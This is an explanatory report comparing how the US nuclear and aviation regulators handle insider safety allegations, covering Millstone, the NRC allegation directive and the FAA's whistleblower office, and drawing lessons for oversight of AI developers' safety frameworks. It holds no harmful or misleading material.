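# How Nuclear and Aviation Regulators Act on Insider Safety Allegations, and What AI Oversight Could Take from Them

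## The two regulators and the insiders who report to them

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the safety of civilian nuclear facilities, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the safety of civil aviation. Each runs a standing program for reports from industry insiders who believe that a company is breaking safety rules or overlooking a hazard. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* calls such a report an allegation, meaning an unverified statement of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated activities. The person who submits it is an alleger. The licensee is the company that holds the NRC licence and is therefore primarily responsible for safety. The FAA's vocabulary is less fixed, and the agency refers to disclosures, complaints and hotline reports.

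The two programs matter to AI policy because the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety promises that outsiders can rarely check. An employee who sees their company break one of these promises can't take the evidence to a program as well established as these two.

### What the agencies approve, and on whose evidence

The NRC licenses commercial nuclear power plants and thousands of users of radioactive material. A power plant's licence is based on its Final Safety Analysis Report, which the plant's owner writes and which describes the plant and the conditions its safety systems can handle. The NRC reviews the report, and the owner then has to keep the plant within the limits it sets out. Much of the later evidence also comes from the owner. Under the rule in force in the 1990s, an owner could change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC, as long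 as its own engineers explained in writing why the change raised no safety question that the NRC had not already reviewed. An owner that discovered it had been operating outside its limits had to report this to the NRC. NRC inspectors check samples of this evidence. In an interview for TIME's March 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, called the commission "essentially an auditing agency" and conceded, "We can miss things." The commission had 3,000 employees and four inspectors for every three plants.

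The FAA certifies the design of an aircraft type, then the manufacturer's production system, then each finished aircraft before delivery. The agency approved production of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of Boeing's best-selling jet, in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Manufacturers do much of such testing themselves and write up the results, because they have the aircraft and the engineers.

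The FAA also lets company employees make some official findings on its behalf, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization (here, a "delegated unit"). The FAA authorizes the company to run the unit, and the company employs and pays the staff. They check designs, test results or finished aircraft against FAA rules and sign for the agency when they find compliance. The case for delegation is that the people who know an airliner best work for its maker, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to repeat their work. However, a unit member who withholds a signature delays their own employer's deliveries.

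The FAA has let Boeing approve more or less of its own work depending on the agency's confidence in the company, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In 2019, after the second of two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took over the final airworthiness approval of every MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors handled the approvals in alternate weeks. After both sides reached similar findings, the FAA handed the approvals for both models back to Boeing in July 2026. These similar findings support that decision for final checks, but they are weaker evidence about earlier work on the factory floor. Mechanics and quality staff already spend all their time there, and the FAA's Administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now spend more time there too.

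### Three kinds of report

A worker who contacts either agency may bring a technical safety concern, an accusation that someone broke the rules on purpose, a complaint about punishment for speaking up, or all three. The agencies separate these because each depends on different facts.

A technical concern involves physical or mathematical facts, such as whether a weld is sound or a cooling calculation is right, and anyone's motives are irrelevant. At the NRC, a panel called the Allegation Review Board assigns the follow-up, which may be an inspection, a request that the licensee examine the matter itself, or a referral to another agency. At the FAA, the Office of Audit and Evaluation receives the report. Under the FAA order *The Office of Audit and Evaluation* (November 2012), it has the FAA office responsible for the subject investigate the concern, and then reviews that investigation.

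An allegation of deliberate violation raises the question of what the accused person knew or intended. The NRC's Office of Investigations handles allegations of "wrongdoing," a term that covers careless disregard of a requirement as well as intentional violations. Under the FAA order, the Office of Audit and Evaluation accepts disclosures about possible violations of aviation law or FAA rules, acts that pose a high risk to safety, and gross misconduct by FAA employees. What a company's managers knew does not affect whether the office accepts a report about the company's conduct. Suspected crimes in either industry can reach federal prosecutors.

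The law forbids employers to fire, demote or otherwise punish workers for protected activity, which means raising a safety concern in a way that the law covers. When a worker files a retaliation complaint, the Labor Department decides whether the employer punished the worker for that reason. For a nuclear worker, the Labor Department can also provide a personal remedy, such as reinstatement or back pay. The NRC cannot, though it can take enforcement action against the employer over the same conduct. In aviation, the Labor Department handles the retaliation complaint, while the Office of Audit and Evaluation tracks the investigation of the safety violation the worker reported. The FAA describes the office's program as one for employees of US air carriers and of their contractors and subcontractors.

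Confidentiality is another reason to separate safety concerns from discrimination concerns. An inspector can often check a valve without revealing who complained about it, but investigating a firing requires naming the person who was fired. The NRC therefore does not normally pursue a discrimination concern when the alleger wants their identity kept confidential.

### How the channels came about

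Protection against retaliation came first, and for nuclear workers it is in section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, as later amended. In December 1982, the NRC and the Labor Department published a memorandum on how they would cooperate. Doubts about how well the NRC protected people who made allegations led it to set up a review team in 1993. The team's January 1994 report recommended, among many other things, a policy statement on workers' freedom to raise concerns. The NRC published a draft of the statement in February 1995.

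The Millstone affair overtook the draft. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer with Northeast Utilities in Connecticut, and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC about refuelling at Unit 1 of the company's Millstone plant. During refuelling, operators move hot used fuel from the reactor into a cooling pool. Millstone's safety report assumed that they would normally move part of the core after 150 hours of cooling, and would move the whole core only in an abnormal case, after 250 hours. In practice they routinely moved the whole core, and in ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991 they started before the 250 hours were up. Galatis feared that the pool could boil if its main cooling system failed while it held the full core. According to TIME, supervisors denied the problem for 18 months, and consultants whom the company brought in to prove Galatis wrong ended up agreeing with him. *Staff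 Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) summarized the petition as accusing the company of knowingly violating its licence for about 20 years and obtaining licence amendments through false statements. According to a letter from the chairman of the NRC (1995), the agency's inspector general found no cover-up, but did find that regional staff had known about the full-core moves without knowing that they departed from the safety report, and that headquarters had missed chances to evaluate them. Representative Sam Gejdenson wrote to the chairman (U.S. House of Representatives, 1996) that inspectors had often assumed from other plants that the practice was allowed. Scrutiny then spread to the whole site. All three units stayed shut for about two years, and in December 1997 the NRC imposed a $2.1 million penalty for a wider set of violations. On refuelling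 itself, the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) upheld Galatis in part. It cited four violations, committed in careless disregard of NRC rules, for moving fuel too early, cooling the pool in ways that no procedure covered, and giving the NRC incomplete information. It did not cite the routine moving of the whole core, which the NRC itself had encouraged.

The NRC concluded that the early fuel moves at Millstone had no actual safety consequences, since the pool never exceeded its temperature limit. But a wider NRC review found that nine sites with fifteen reactors had to change either their licensing documents or their practices because the two did not match.

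The NRC published *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* in May 1996 as a result of the 1993 review, not Galatis's petition. In it, the NRC said it expected licensees and their contractors to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to take concerns to their own management and to the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC encouraged but did not require companies to offer a second route, such as an ombudsman or an employee concerns program, for workers who do not want to go to their supervisor. Some commenters had thought the draft too prescriptive. Others saw no need for a policy if the NRC would use its existing civil and criminal sanctions, or feared that telling workers to go to their employer would discourage them from coming to the agency. The NRC cut a sentence in response to that fear but kept the expectation that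 workers will normally tell their employer before, or at the same time as, the regulator.

At Millstone, the NRC soon made the expectation a requirement. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), issued that October, barred any unit from restarting until the company had a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. An outside organization approved by the NRC would oversee the plan and report its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter. The agency had counted an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone and took the number as a sign that the company's own channels did not work. Most of these allegations had little safety significance, though a few had some. The review group behind the order also traced faults in the NRC's own handling of Millstone allegations partly to an attitude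 that they were "a necessary burden", and warned that the same faults could exist across the agency (NRC, 1996).

Congress gave aviation workers their own law against retaliation in 2000, when it passed AIR21. The Labor Department applies the law's whistleblower provision (49 U.S.C. § 42121). The FAA had no single office for safety disclosures until December 8, 2008, when it created the Office of Audit and Evaluation. In a December 2010 order setting out the office's structure and duties, the FAA acknowledged that its four hotlines and other entry points had followed different procedures and timetables without coordination. At that stage the office's director reported to the agency's chief lawyer, and the office could neither judge the technical merits of a safety issue nor recommend how to resolve a particular case. In January 2012 the FAA moved the office directly under its Administrator.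 A month later Congress gave the office a basis in statute and the job of recommending corrective action, although other FAA offices remained responsible for carrying out corrections. The FAA's description of its *Office of Audit and Evaluation* presents the office's independence as a way to avoid conflicts of interest.

Nuclear regulation is changing again. In a September 18 letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote that the agency is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents and has completed a reorganization. The committee is concerned that the NRC may not have weighed the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight. Anyone who wants to copy an NRC procedure should therefore check that it is still in force.

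### What an AI developer's safety framework is

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It then describes how the company will test for them, what result will count as a warning, and which safeguards the company must have ready before going further with the model.

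A company can depart from such a document in ways that leave few public traces. Testers may get a week for work that needs a month. A manager may reinterpret a threshold after seeing the result. Staff may use a model inside the company before the promised safeguards work. Employees know of these things from meetings, messages and test logs, while the public sees the framework and whatever report the company issues with the model. Outside testers usually have only the access the company grants them.

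The NRC had inspectors at Millstone, knew that the plant was moving its whole core, and had the safety report on file, but it took an engineer inside the company to compare the practice with the report. Outsiders can read an AI developer's safety framework but can see little of what the developer does, so even more of the evidence has to come from insiders. It is less certain what an agency could do with that evidence. Northeast Utilities' licence bound it to the safety report, whereas a safety framework is largely the developer's own promise, which the developer can rewrite, except where AI laws have begun to hold companies to what they publish.

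## How the NRC receives, screens and closes an allegation

Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations* (January 2024), is the NRC's internal procedure for how its staff and contractors handle allegations. In an invented example, a power plant has to test a valve in a backup cooling system every three months. On Monday, March 3, 2025, after a public meeting, a maintenance technician from the plant tells an NRC engineer that the log shows a test on February 12 that nobody carried out.

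The directive sets time limits for many of the steps that follow, though it softens several of them with "normally". Counted from March 3, they produce these dates:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Report reaches an allegation coordinator | 5 calendar days | March 8, 2025 |
| First meeting of the Allegation Review Board | Normally 30 calendar days | April 2 |
| Acknowledgment letter to the alleger | Normally 30 calendar days | April 2 |
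| Status letters to the alleger | Normally every 180 days or sooner | August 30, then February 26, 2026 |
| New board meetings on an open allegation | 6 months after receipt, then about every 4 months | September 3, then early January 2026 |

The NRC has no deadline for finishing a case. It aims to complete simple cases within six months if they involve neither wrongdoing nor discrimination, but the technician is reporting a false record, and investigations of that kind can take a year.

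### Intake

Any NRC employee may receive an allegation, so the technician did not have to find the right office. The agency trains new employees to recognize allegations, normally within 30 days of their start. Workers can also call a safety hotline, write a letter or send an email. If an NRC employee comes across a claim about a nuclear safety problem on television, in a newspaper or on social media, the agency can treat it as an allegation and the person who made it as an alleger, even if that person never contacted the NRC. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a companion guide for staff, has separate instructions for media reports and for allegations too vague to evaluate.

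The NRC sets no threshold for accepting a concern that fits its definition of an allegation, so the technician needs neither documents nor proof of danger. The concern need not describe a potential violation either, according to *Meeting of Organization of Agreement States (OAS)* (Hawkins, 2025), an NRC allegation coordinator's presentation to state regulators. The directive gives the example of a plant where people are afraid to raise safety concerns. No regulation directly covers that condition, so the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation for it. The agency still accepts the concern because frightened workers may not report other problems.

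The definition leaves out some reports, often because another procedure covers them. Formal petitions, such as the one George Galatis filed over Millstone, have their own process, and complaints about NRC employees go to the agency's inspector general. The NRC also excludes problems that a plant has already entered in its corrective action program, the company's system for recording and fixing faults, unless the worker can say why the company has not handled the problem properly or will not do so. A worker who followed the NRC's advice and told the employer first therefore has to explain what was wrong with the employer's response.

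If the technician asks to speak off the record, the engineer must refuse and explain that the NRC accepts all information officially and acts on it. The technician may stay anonymous, but if he leaves no contact details, the NRC cannot send him letters or ask follow-up questions. The agency probably loses some tips by refusing, because some people want advice before they commit themselves, but no NRC employee has to keep a hazard secret because of a private promise.

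The engineer writes up the conversation, sends it to the allegation coordinator at the regional office responsible for the plant, and keeps no copy. The coordinator opens a numbered file and enters each concern separately in a database that staff cannot search by the alleger's name. A typical allegation contains one to three concerns, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. The technician's contains two: the plant may be relying on an untested valve, and someone may have falsified a record. The second is potential wrongdoing, which staff must look for even if the alleger never mentions it.

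Until the board has met, staff generally may not check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the company. A concern can therefore wait a month before anyone looks at the equipment. The delay is useful, though, because an inspector who asks about a particular valve test could alert the person who faked it or reveal which technician reported it.

### The Allegation Review Board

An Allegation Review Board has at least three members: a senior manager as chair, the allegation coordinator, and another responsible person from the office handling the case. When the allegation involves wrongdoing or discrimination, an investigator from the Office of Investigations and an NRC lawyer should attend as advisers. Either one who is absent must review the board's decisions afterwards. The chair makes the final decision, and the minutes must record the reasons.

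For most concerns about a particular plant, the regional office that oversees the plant also supplies the board's members. They are likely to know the plant well, but they may have to judge a practice that their own region's inspectors had accepted, as inspectors did with the refuelling practice at Millstone.

The board considers the safety significance of each concern separately, then assigns follow-up work and target dates to match. In the valve case, the members would want to know whether a second valve could do the same job and when the first was last tested. The directive gives the board no scale for scoring safety significance, but investigations do get a formal priority of high, normal or low.

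The board can choose one or more of the following:

- an inspection or technical review by NRC staff;
- a request for information, which asks the licensee to examine the concern and report back;
- an investigation by the Office of Investigations;
- a referral to another agency, or use of another agency's findings.

The board can also decide that no action is necessary, as the NRC tells prospective allegers. A concern accepted at intake therefore reaches the board but may not be investigated.

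The directive encourages boards to ask the licensee when appropriate, because the company has the staff, equipment and records at hand, but the NRC generally avoids this when it could expose the alleger or spoil an investigation. A letter about the February 12 test could do both. At its March 25 meeting, the board instead assigns an inspector to compare the log with the plant's operating data and to watch the next test. It also asks the Office of Investigations, with normal priority, to find out who made the entry and why. The inspector has to coordinate with the investigators before starting.

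Investigators need a rule that someone may have broken, so NRC staff are supposed to supply a draft notice of violation identifying the regulation at the first board meeting or soon after. If the technician's account is too vague for that, the board first has staff ask the technician for more detail. It can also borrow an investigator to conduct interviews without opening a full investigation.

The Office of Investigations spends up to 90 days on preliminary work before it sets an expected completion date. It can drop a case if the alleged conduct would break no NRC requirement even if it happened, and it can consider its limited resources when deciding. NRC managers who disagree can take the dispute to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official. A dropped case goes back to the technical staff, who can inspect, question the company or close the matter.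 The NRC therefore needs an applicable requirement to investigate wrongdoing, but not to examine a technical concern.

On April 1 the coordinator sends the technician the acknowledgment letter. It restates both concerns, explains how far the NRC can protect the technician's identity, and names people to contact. The restatement lets the technician correct any misunderstanding before the agency spends months on the wrong question. If new information changes the safety significance of a concern, the board should meet again without waiting for the six-month review.

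### Urgent hazards and pending decisions

The NRC follows a different procedure for what it calls an overriding safety issue, an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. The engineer's supervisor and the coordinator check every new allegation for such a threat. If the technician had said that the valve was stuck shut and that the only other valve able to do its job was out for repair, they would have alerted senior managers, who could have contacted the plant before any board met. The board would then have met as soon as practicable to confirm the managers' actions and plan the rest of the response.

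In such a case the NRC normally calls the licensee and confirms the request in writing. It can do this even if the details might reveal the technician's identity, or if the managers who receive the call are the ones the technician accused. Staff try to tell the technician, but under the standard procedure they do not wait for an answer.

Acting quickly can also damage an investigation by revealing to the company what the NRC knows. The head of the office handling the allegation asks the Office of Investigations what harm the call or an early inspection would do. The handling office then decides whether the danger justifies that harm, including the possible loss of a criminal prosecution.

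An allegation may also arrive while the NRC is deciding whether to grant a licence or let a plant begin some operation. If it bears on a finding that the staff must make, they must judge whether they can still make that finding, considering how likely the allegation is to prove true and how much it would matter. If the NRC does not expect to resolve the allegation in time, the office handling it assesses its safety significance in writing and recommends whether to delay or restrict the approval. When possible, this assessment should reach the licensing staff at least 30 working days before the company expects to be ready. The NRC can grant an approval while an allegation is open, but someone must explain in writing why the decision can or cannot go ahead.

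### What inspectors at the plant learn

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and requires its managers to tell them about open allegations and past trends at their plant. Managers also tell visiting inspectors about allegations in the areas they are due to inspect, and about others where appropriate. They withhold the alleger's identity unless the inspector is assigned to evaluate that allegation and needs to know who made it.

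In the valve case, the resident inspector learns that the regional office has an open concern about test records for the backup cooling system, but doesn't need to know who raised it. During ordinary work, the inspector might notice other tests that took implausibly little time, or the same signature on two jobs done at the same time, and can report this to the coordinator.

The licensee should not be able to tell an inspection prompted by an allegation from a routine one. Inspection reports describe the problem without mentioning that anyone raised it, and staff need approval from the regional administrator or a headquarters office director before telling a licensee that an allegation prompted an inspection. Very rarely, the board may make this public, for instance to encourage other workers to come forward. It discusses doing so with the alleger first and normally does not proceed if they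 object. Leaving out the alleger's name protects them less when only a few people could have known the facts.

### Closing the allegation

In May the inspector watches the valve pass its test, but the plant's data show that the valve never moved on February 12. The technician was right about the missed test, although the valve works. NRC staff record what they examined, how thoroughly, and whether the concern was valid, and a branch chief has to agree with the basis for closing the allegation.

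The allegation stays open because the NRC must resolve both concerns before closing it. Because only the investigation is outstanding, the board can skip its September meeting, and regional managers instead follow the case in their regular talks with the investigators. The technician learns little more from the August status letter than that the review of the suspected falsification is still in progress.

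In January 2026 the investigators conclude that a supervisor signed for the test knowing that nobody had done it. They inform the Justice Department, which can consider a prosecution but in this example declines the case. If it had accepted, the NRC would generally have suspended its own enforcement work and kept the allegation open. The technician still has to wait, because when the NRC is considering enforcement action, it normally tells the company the result of an investigation before it tells the alleger. It can tell the alleger before it has decided on a penalty, however. The NRC sends the closure letter on February 24, two days before the next status letter is due, so it doesn't need to send that one.

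Under the directive, a closure letter must set out the facts and the NRC's evaluation and conclusion for each concern. If the NRC asked the licensee to examine the concern, the letter must also describe the licensee's answer and what the NRC staff did to check it.

The NRC staff may confirm what the alleger saw but not substantiate the concern, because they find no safety problem or violation. The letter should then acknowledge the accurate information and explain why it did not amount to an inadequacy. The board and the coordinator can also close a concern because they lack the information to reach a conclusion.

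Letters about security matters give less detail, to avoid helping an attacker. For a weakness that might affect many sites, the NRC repeats the alleger's concern but gives no details of its evaluation or conclusion, so the alleger cannot judge whether the agency understood the problem. For less sensitive concerns, staff can give more detail in person to a current member of the plant's security force.

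If the technician thinks the NRC got something wrong, they can write back. The coordinator and the responsible staff compare the objection with the closure letter, the board must meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days. This gives allegers a real chance to point out errors, but the office that reached the conclusion also reviews the objection.

### The 2026 reorganization

When the NRC issued the directive, its Office of Enforcement ran the allegation program. In May 2025 a presidential order directed the NRC to reorganize, mainly to speed up licensing, and in 2026 the Office of Enforcement and the Office of Investigations both lost their separate status. The NRC's *Changes Ahead*, published in April 2026, set midsummer as the target for completing the reorganization. By September the Senate Appropriations Committee described it as complete.

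Most of the allegation program now belongs to the new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which also runs inspections of operating reactors. The NRC's April 2026 notice, *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, set out a plan to split the allegations staff between the new office and the office that regulates nuclear materials, with the new office overseeing the whole program. The NRC conceded that splitting up a central enforcement office might reduce efficiency somewhat, but expected licensing, inspection and enforcement staff to work together better. The Office of Investigations would become a division of the new office because about 70 percent of its work concerned reactors.

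The NRC's later *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* page describes the units more fully. An Allegations and Enforcement Branch supports the allegation program across the agency. Allegations Teams process cases for headquarters offices and coordinate review boards, and a support branch in each of the four regions helps manage allegations there. Investigators work from a northern and a southern field office, each covering two regions.

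The reorganization can leave in place the steps that the technician's report went through, and a worker would probably notice little difference at intake. In *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, Camacho (2026) reported that NRC staff who spoke to E&E News saw the reorganization as a bureaucratic and political change more than a change to their daily work. But Camacho also reported plans to cut safety and security inspections. If inspectors have less time, boards may rely more on the accused company's own account.

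The larger change is that investigators now share a supervisor with the regional administrators, who report to the director of the new office, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026). Under the directive, investigators and inspection managers who disagreed about a case could appeal to an official above both of their offices. For reactor cases, a single director now manages both groups. Disputes may end sooner, but an investigator who wants to pursue a case against the wishes of the inspection managers has less independence than before. The NRC says the new division will keep its investigations independent and have the power to issue subpoenas.

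Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, linked the end of the separate enforcement office to a shift of attention and resources to licensing. Its analysis, *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, also said it was unclear which part of the agency would handle daily enforcement work. The allegation program kept running, and the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* counts unresolved allegations at individual plants through June 2026.

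The January 2024 directive appears to be still in force, though the evidence is not conclusive. *Volume 8*, the NRC's list of its oversight directives, shows that version as active, but on a page last updated in February 2024. In August 2025 Hawkins still referred staff and state regulators to Directive 8.8, and added that the NRC was reviewing the allegation process for efficiencies. The agency can also change its practice through interim memoranda without reissuing the directive. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records a July revision to related guidance, which added a topic on allegers who themselves took part in deliberate misconduct. Under the 2024 text, the director of the Office of Enforcement still appoints the adviser who oversees the whole allegation program.

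## How the FAA receives and investigates insider reports

The NRC puts every allegation about a plant before a review board. The FAA receives reports through several channels, and who investigates depends largely on which channel a person uses. Its Office of Audit and Evaluation tracks most of the reports but investigates only some of them itself.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who normally investigates |
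|---|---|---|
| FAA Hotline | Anyone | The FAA division responsible for the subject |
| AIR21 program | Employees of US airlines and aircraft or component makers, and of their contractors and subcontractors | The FAA division that oversees the company |
| Internal whistleblower program | FAA employees | The Office of Audit and Evaluation, sometimes with experts from other offices |
| Local FAA office | Anyone | The local office |

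The hotline takes reports by phone, email, web form and post. Under the FAA's hotline order (2022), urgent calls outside office hours go to the agency's operations center, which passes them to an air safety investigator. The hotline produced more than 5,500 referrals to FAA offices in fiscal 2022, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023). That figure is a poor measure of insider reporting, because it includes reports from the public and complaints about fraud or misconduct inside the FAA.

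The FAA's *Programs* page describes the AIR21 program, named after the 2000 law, as a place for people who have faced job discrimination for reporting violations, but many cases in the annual reports mention no punishment. A report must concern a violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard. The FAA says in its answers to common questions that standards include approved training programs and accepted or approved manuals. A mechanic can therefore report an airline for not following its own FAA-accepted maintenance manual.

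Some insider safety allegations reach the FAA through the Labor Department. Workers file retaliation complaints with the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has agreed to notify the FAA promptly, according to the law firm Zuckerman Law.

FAA employees can use the hotline or the internal program. They can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, though the Office of Audit and Evaluation may still conduct the resulting investigation.

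The FAA also tells industry workers that they can go straight to the nearest office of its Flight Standards Service, which oversees airlines and repair stations, or to the office that oversees their manufacturer. The FAA's *Handling and Investigating Complaints* (2020), a one-year notice that Flight Standards planned to add to its inspectors' handbook, required staff to acknowledge a complaint within 10 business days. Staff also had to enter safety complaints in the hotline so that the Office of Audit and Evaluation could track them. The exceptions were mostly matters such as drones and unidentified low-flying aircraft. If the local office was responsible for the subject, it had to start investigating at once, without waiting for the hotline to send the complaint back.

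### What the Office of Audit and Evaluation does itself

The office investigates disclosures by FAA employees, either on its own or with technical experts from elsewhere in the agency. It sends its findings and recommendations to the division concerned and to the Administrator, who must reply formally.

In one case, an FAA inspector alleged that managers in the office overseeing an airline had let it carry passengers in aircraft that did not meet airworthiness limits. The FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2020* (2021) states that the audit office substantiated the allegation. Flight Standards had no process for allowing such flights, and its guidance on handling violations that airlines disclosed was inadequate. The audit office made six recommendations, and the head of aviation safety agreed with them.

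An internal investigation can also lead to changes even if it does not substantiate the allegation. A whistleblower told the Office of Special Counsel that slow reviews by the FAA's medical office had left about 1,200 people with medical certificates they might not qualify for. The Office of Audit and Evaluation did not substantiate this, but the FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) recommended that the medical office review its staffing. The FAA has since increased its medical officers from 52 to 78, according to Ryan, in *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*.

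The Office of Audit and Evaluation screens industry reports and hands most of them to the FAA's operating divisions. Flight Standards receives those about airlines, charter operators and repair stations, and the Aircraft Certification Service receives those about manufacturers. A few go to the divisions for medicine, hazardous materials or airports. The office then reviews the divisions' work and monitors corrective action.

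The small office that checks the FAA's investigations also manages the agency's dealings with outside auditors. In fiscal 2021 it reviewed 24 audit reports and drafted responses to them, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office* (2022).

In 2020, Congress renamed the office the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations and required an ombudsman to advise whistleblowers. The FAA kept the old name, which it thought employees knew, and set up two units inside the office, one for the ombudsman and one for investigations. It appointed the first ombudsman in August 2022. Eight FAA employees consulted the ombudsman in the remaining weeks of that fiscal year, seven of them about retaliation. By January 2023, the ombudsman, Erika Vincent, was also the office's acting director, so the person advising whistleblowers was running the office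 that might investigate their disclosures.

The director's post was vacant again in April 2026, when an FAA organization chart listed Barbara Barnet as acting deputy director. The Secretary of Transportation is supposed to appoint a director for a five-year term. A fixed term should make it easier for the director to criticize the divisions, but an acting official does not have one.

In January the FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganization in its history, with no reductions in force. An Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization takes over the work of the old aviation safety organization, which included Flight Standards and Aircraft Certification. The announcement's list of nine organizations does not include the Office of Audit and Evaluation. As a staff office under the Administrator, it may stay where it is, and the April chart still shows it there.

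Public information about the office's cases has become scarce. The law requires a report to Congress every year, but the latest whistleblower report in the FAA's *Reports to Congress* list dates from 2023, even though the list has several entries from 2026. Congress included a section on peer review of the office in its 2024 bill to reauthorize the FAA.

### An industry worker's report, step by step

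In December 2020, a mechanic at a manufacturer reported that someone had misused his personal stamp to sign off work that nobody had done. He also reported an improper repair where a structural beam met the skin of a new aircraft. According to the FAA's annual report, Aircraft Certification found a violation, and corrective or enforcement action was complete. The FAA's orders set out how the agency should handle a report like his.

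**Screening.** The Office of Audit and Evaluation decides whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that conduct it covers occurred. This is a higher bar than the NRC sets at intake. The FAA's 2014 order on the office also excludes matters that are before a court or already under an FAA enforcement investigation, unless they involve retaliation.

In fiscal 2022, the office received 154 disclosures from FAA employees and industry. It referred 70 for investigation, moved 35 to the hotline, and decided the other 49 needed no further investigation because they were duplicates, had already been investigated, or did not describe a violation. Some reports also go no further because they contain too little information, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, which summarized a Seattle Times investigation. Hotline analysts are supposed to try to contact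 the person who filed the report for more details first.

The mechanic had an advantage because a stamp on unfinished work leaves a record. Someone who suspects that managers are hiding test results may have no similar record to show, and only an investigation could produce the evidence.

The office sends the report to the responsible division. In Flight Standards, a headquarters branch then assigns hotline reports to the local office that oversees the company. Inspectors there know the company's manuals, history and staff, so they can start quickly.

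Investigators must address every allegation in a hotline report, contact the person who made it if they can, review the documents supplied, and interview any witnesses that person identified. Someone who reports anonymously can't be contacted and gets no reply. The AIR21 program does not accept anonymous reports.

A hotline user who wants confidentiality can either let the investigating office have their contact details or have a hotline analyst relay questions and answers. In AIR21 cases, the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint* says the agency will keep the worker's identity from the company, and inspectors do not reveal that a whistleblower prompted their visit. But OSHA has to name the worker to the employer if there is also a retaliation complaint. In February 2022, an FAA employee reported misuse of confidential complainant information and of the hotline password. The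 Office of Audit and Evaluation investigated and made recommendations to Flight Standards and its parent organization.

A division has 45 business days (about nine weeks) to return its report of investigation on an ordinary hotline case. The limit is 90 business days for medical matters and 180 for suspected unapproved parts. Flight Standards wanted its local offices to finish seven business days earlier, to leave time for its own review. Investigators can ask for an extension by email.

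The 2014 order sets no fixed number of days for whistleblower disclosures, and these can take much longer. For fiscal 2021, the FAA listed 20 of 57 referred cases as still awaiting a report. One case, listed as under investigation, dated from October 2020, the first month of that fiscal year. In that case, a human resources manager had reported that a charter operator hired a mechanic and two pilots without completing drug and alcohol checks.

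In a hotline report, investigators must state whether they substantiated each allegation in full, in part or not at all. If they substantiated it even partly, they must also state whether the conduct broke a regulation, order, standard or policy. As at the NRC, an allegation can be true without amounting to a violation. If they found a violation but no corrective action was taken, they must explain why none was needed.

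**The sufficiency review.** The division sends its report on an AIR21 case to the Office of Audit and Evaluation for "evaluation and approval". The office judges whether the investigation was accurate, thorough, fair and in line with procedure. For hotline cases, an analyst checks that the report addresses each allegation and matches the supporting documents, and can ask for a revision. Flight Standards has its headquarters branch review the local office's report before passing it on.

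The annual reports record most finished industry cases as either a violation or no violation of a regulation, order or standard. These categories fit a clear breach, such as a misused stamp, better than a practice that is legal but dangerous. The office accepts reports about high risks as well as violations, but a worker who is right about such a risk may still get a result of "no violation". A case with a violation stays open until the corrective action is complete.

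A hotline user who left contact details should receive a written answer within five business days of the office accepting the investigators' report. The answer consists of a cover letter and a copy of that report, normally without the supporting evidence. Flight Standards told its staff to write a final response even when they found nothing wrong, to address the person's actual concerns and, when possible, to avoid generalities. Because of privacy law, staff could not give details of any enforcement action, so a worker may learn that the allegation was correct without learning what the FAA made the company do about it.

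A hotline user who disagrees with the outcome can appeal in writing, with reasons and evidence. If the Office of Audit and Evaluation accepts the appeal, it sends the case back to the office that investigated it.

### When a division investigates work that it approved

The division that oversees a company has usually approved some of what the company does. Aircraft Certification approves designs and production systems, while Flight Standards accepts manuals and training programs. If a worker reports that an approved procedure is unsafe, an investigator who agrees may also have to conclude that a colleague made a mistake. The investigator may also depend on the company's cooperation later. These pressures can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who once judged a practice acceptable are likely to find the same arguments convincing again.

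The hotline order addresses part of this problem. Under the order, when a report alleges wrongdoing by FAA employees, the investigators should have no involvement in the matter and should not work in the office that the report names. The rule does not mention reports that accuse only a company. A mechanic who reports a bad repair may not know that an FAA inspector accepted it, so the report can reach that inspector's office without triggering the rule.

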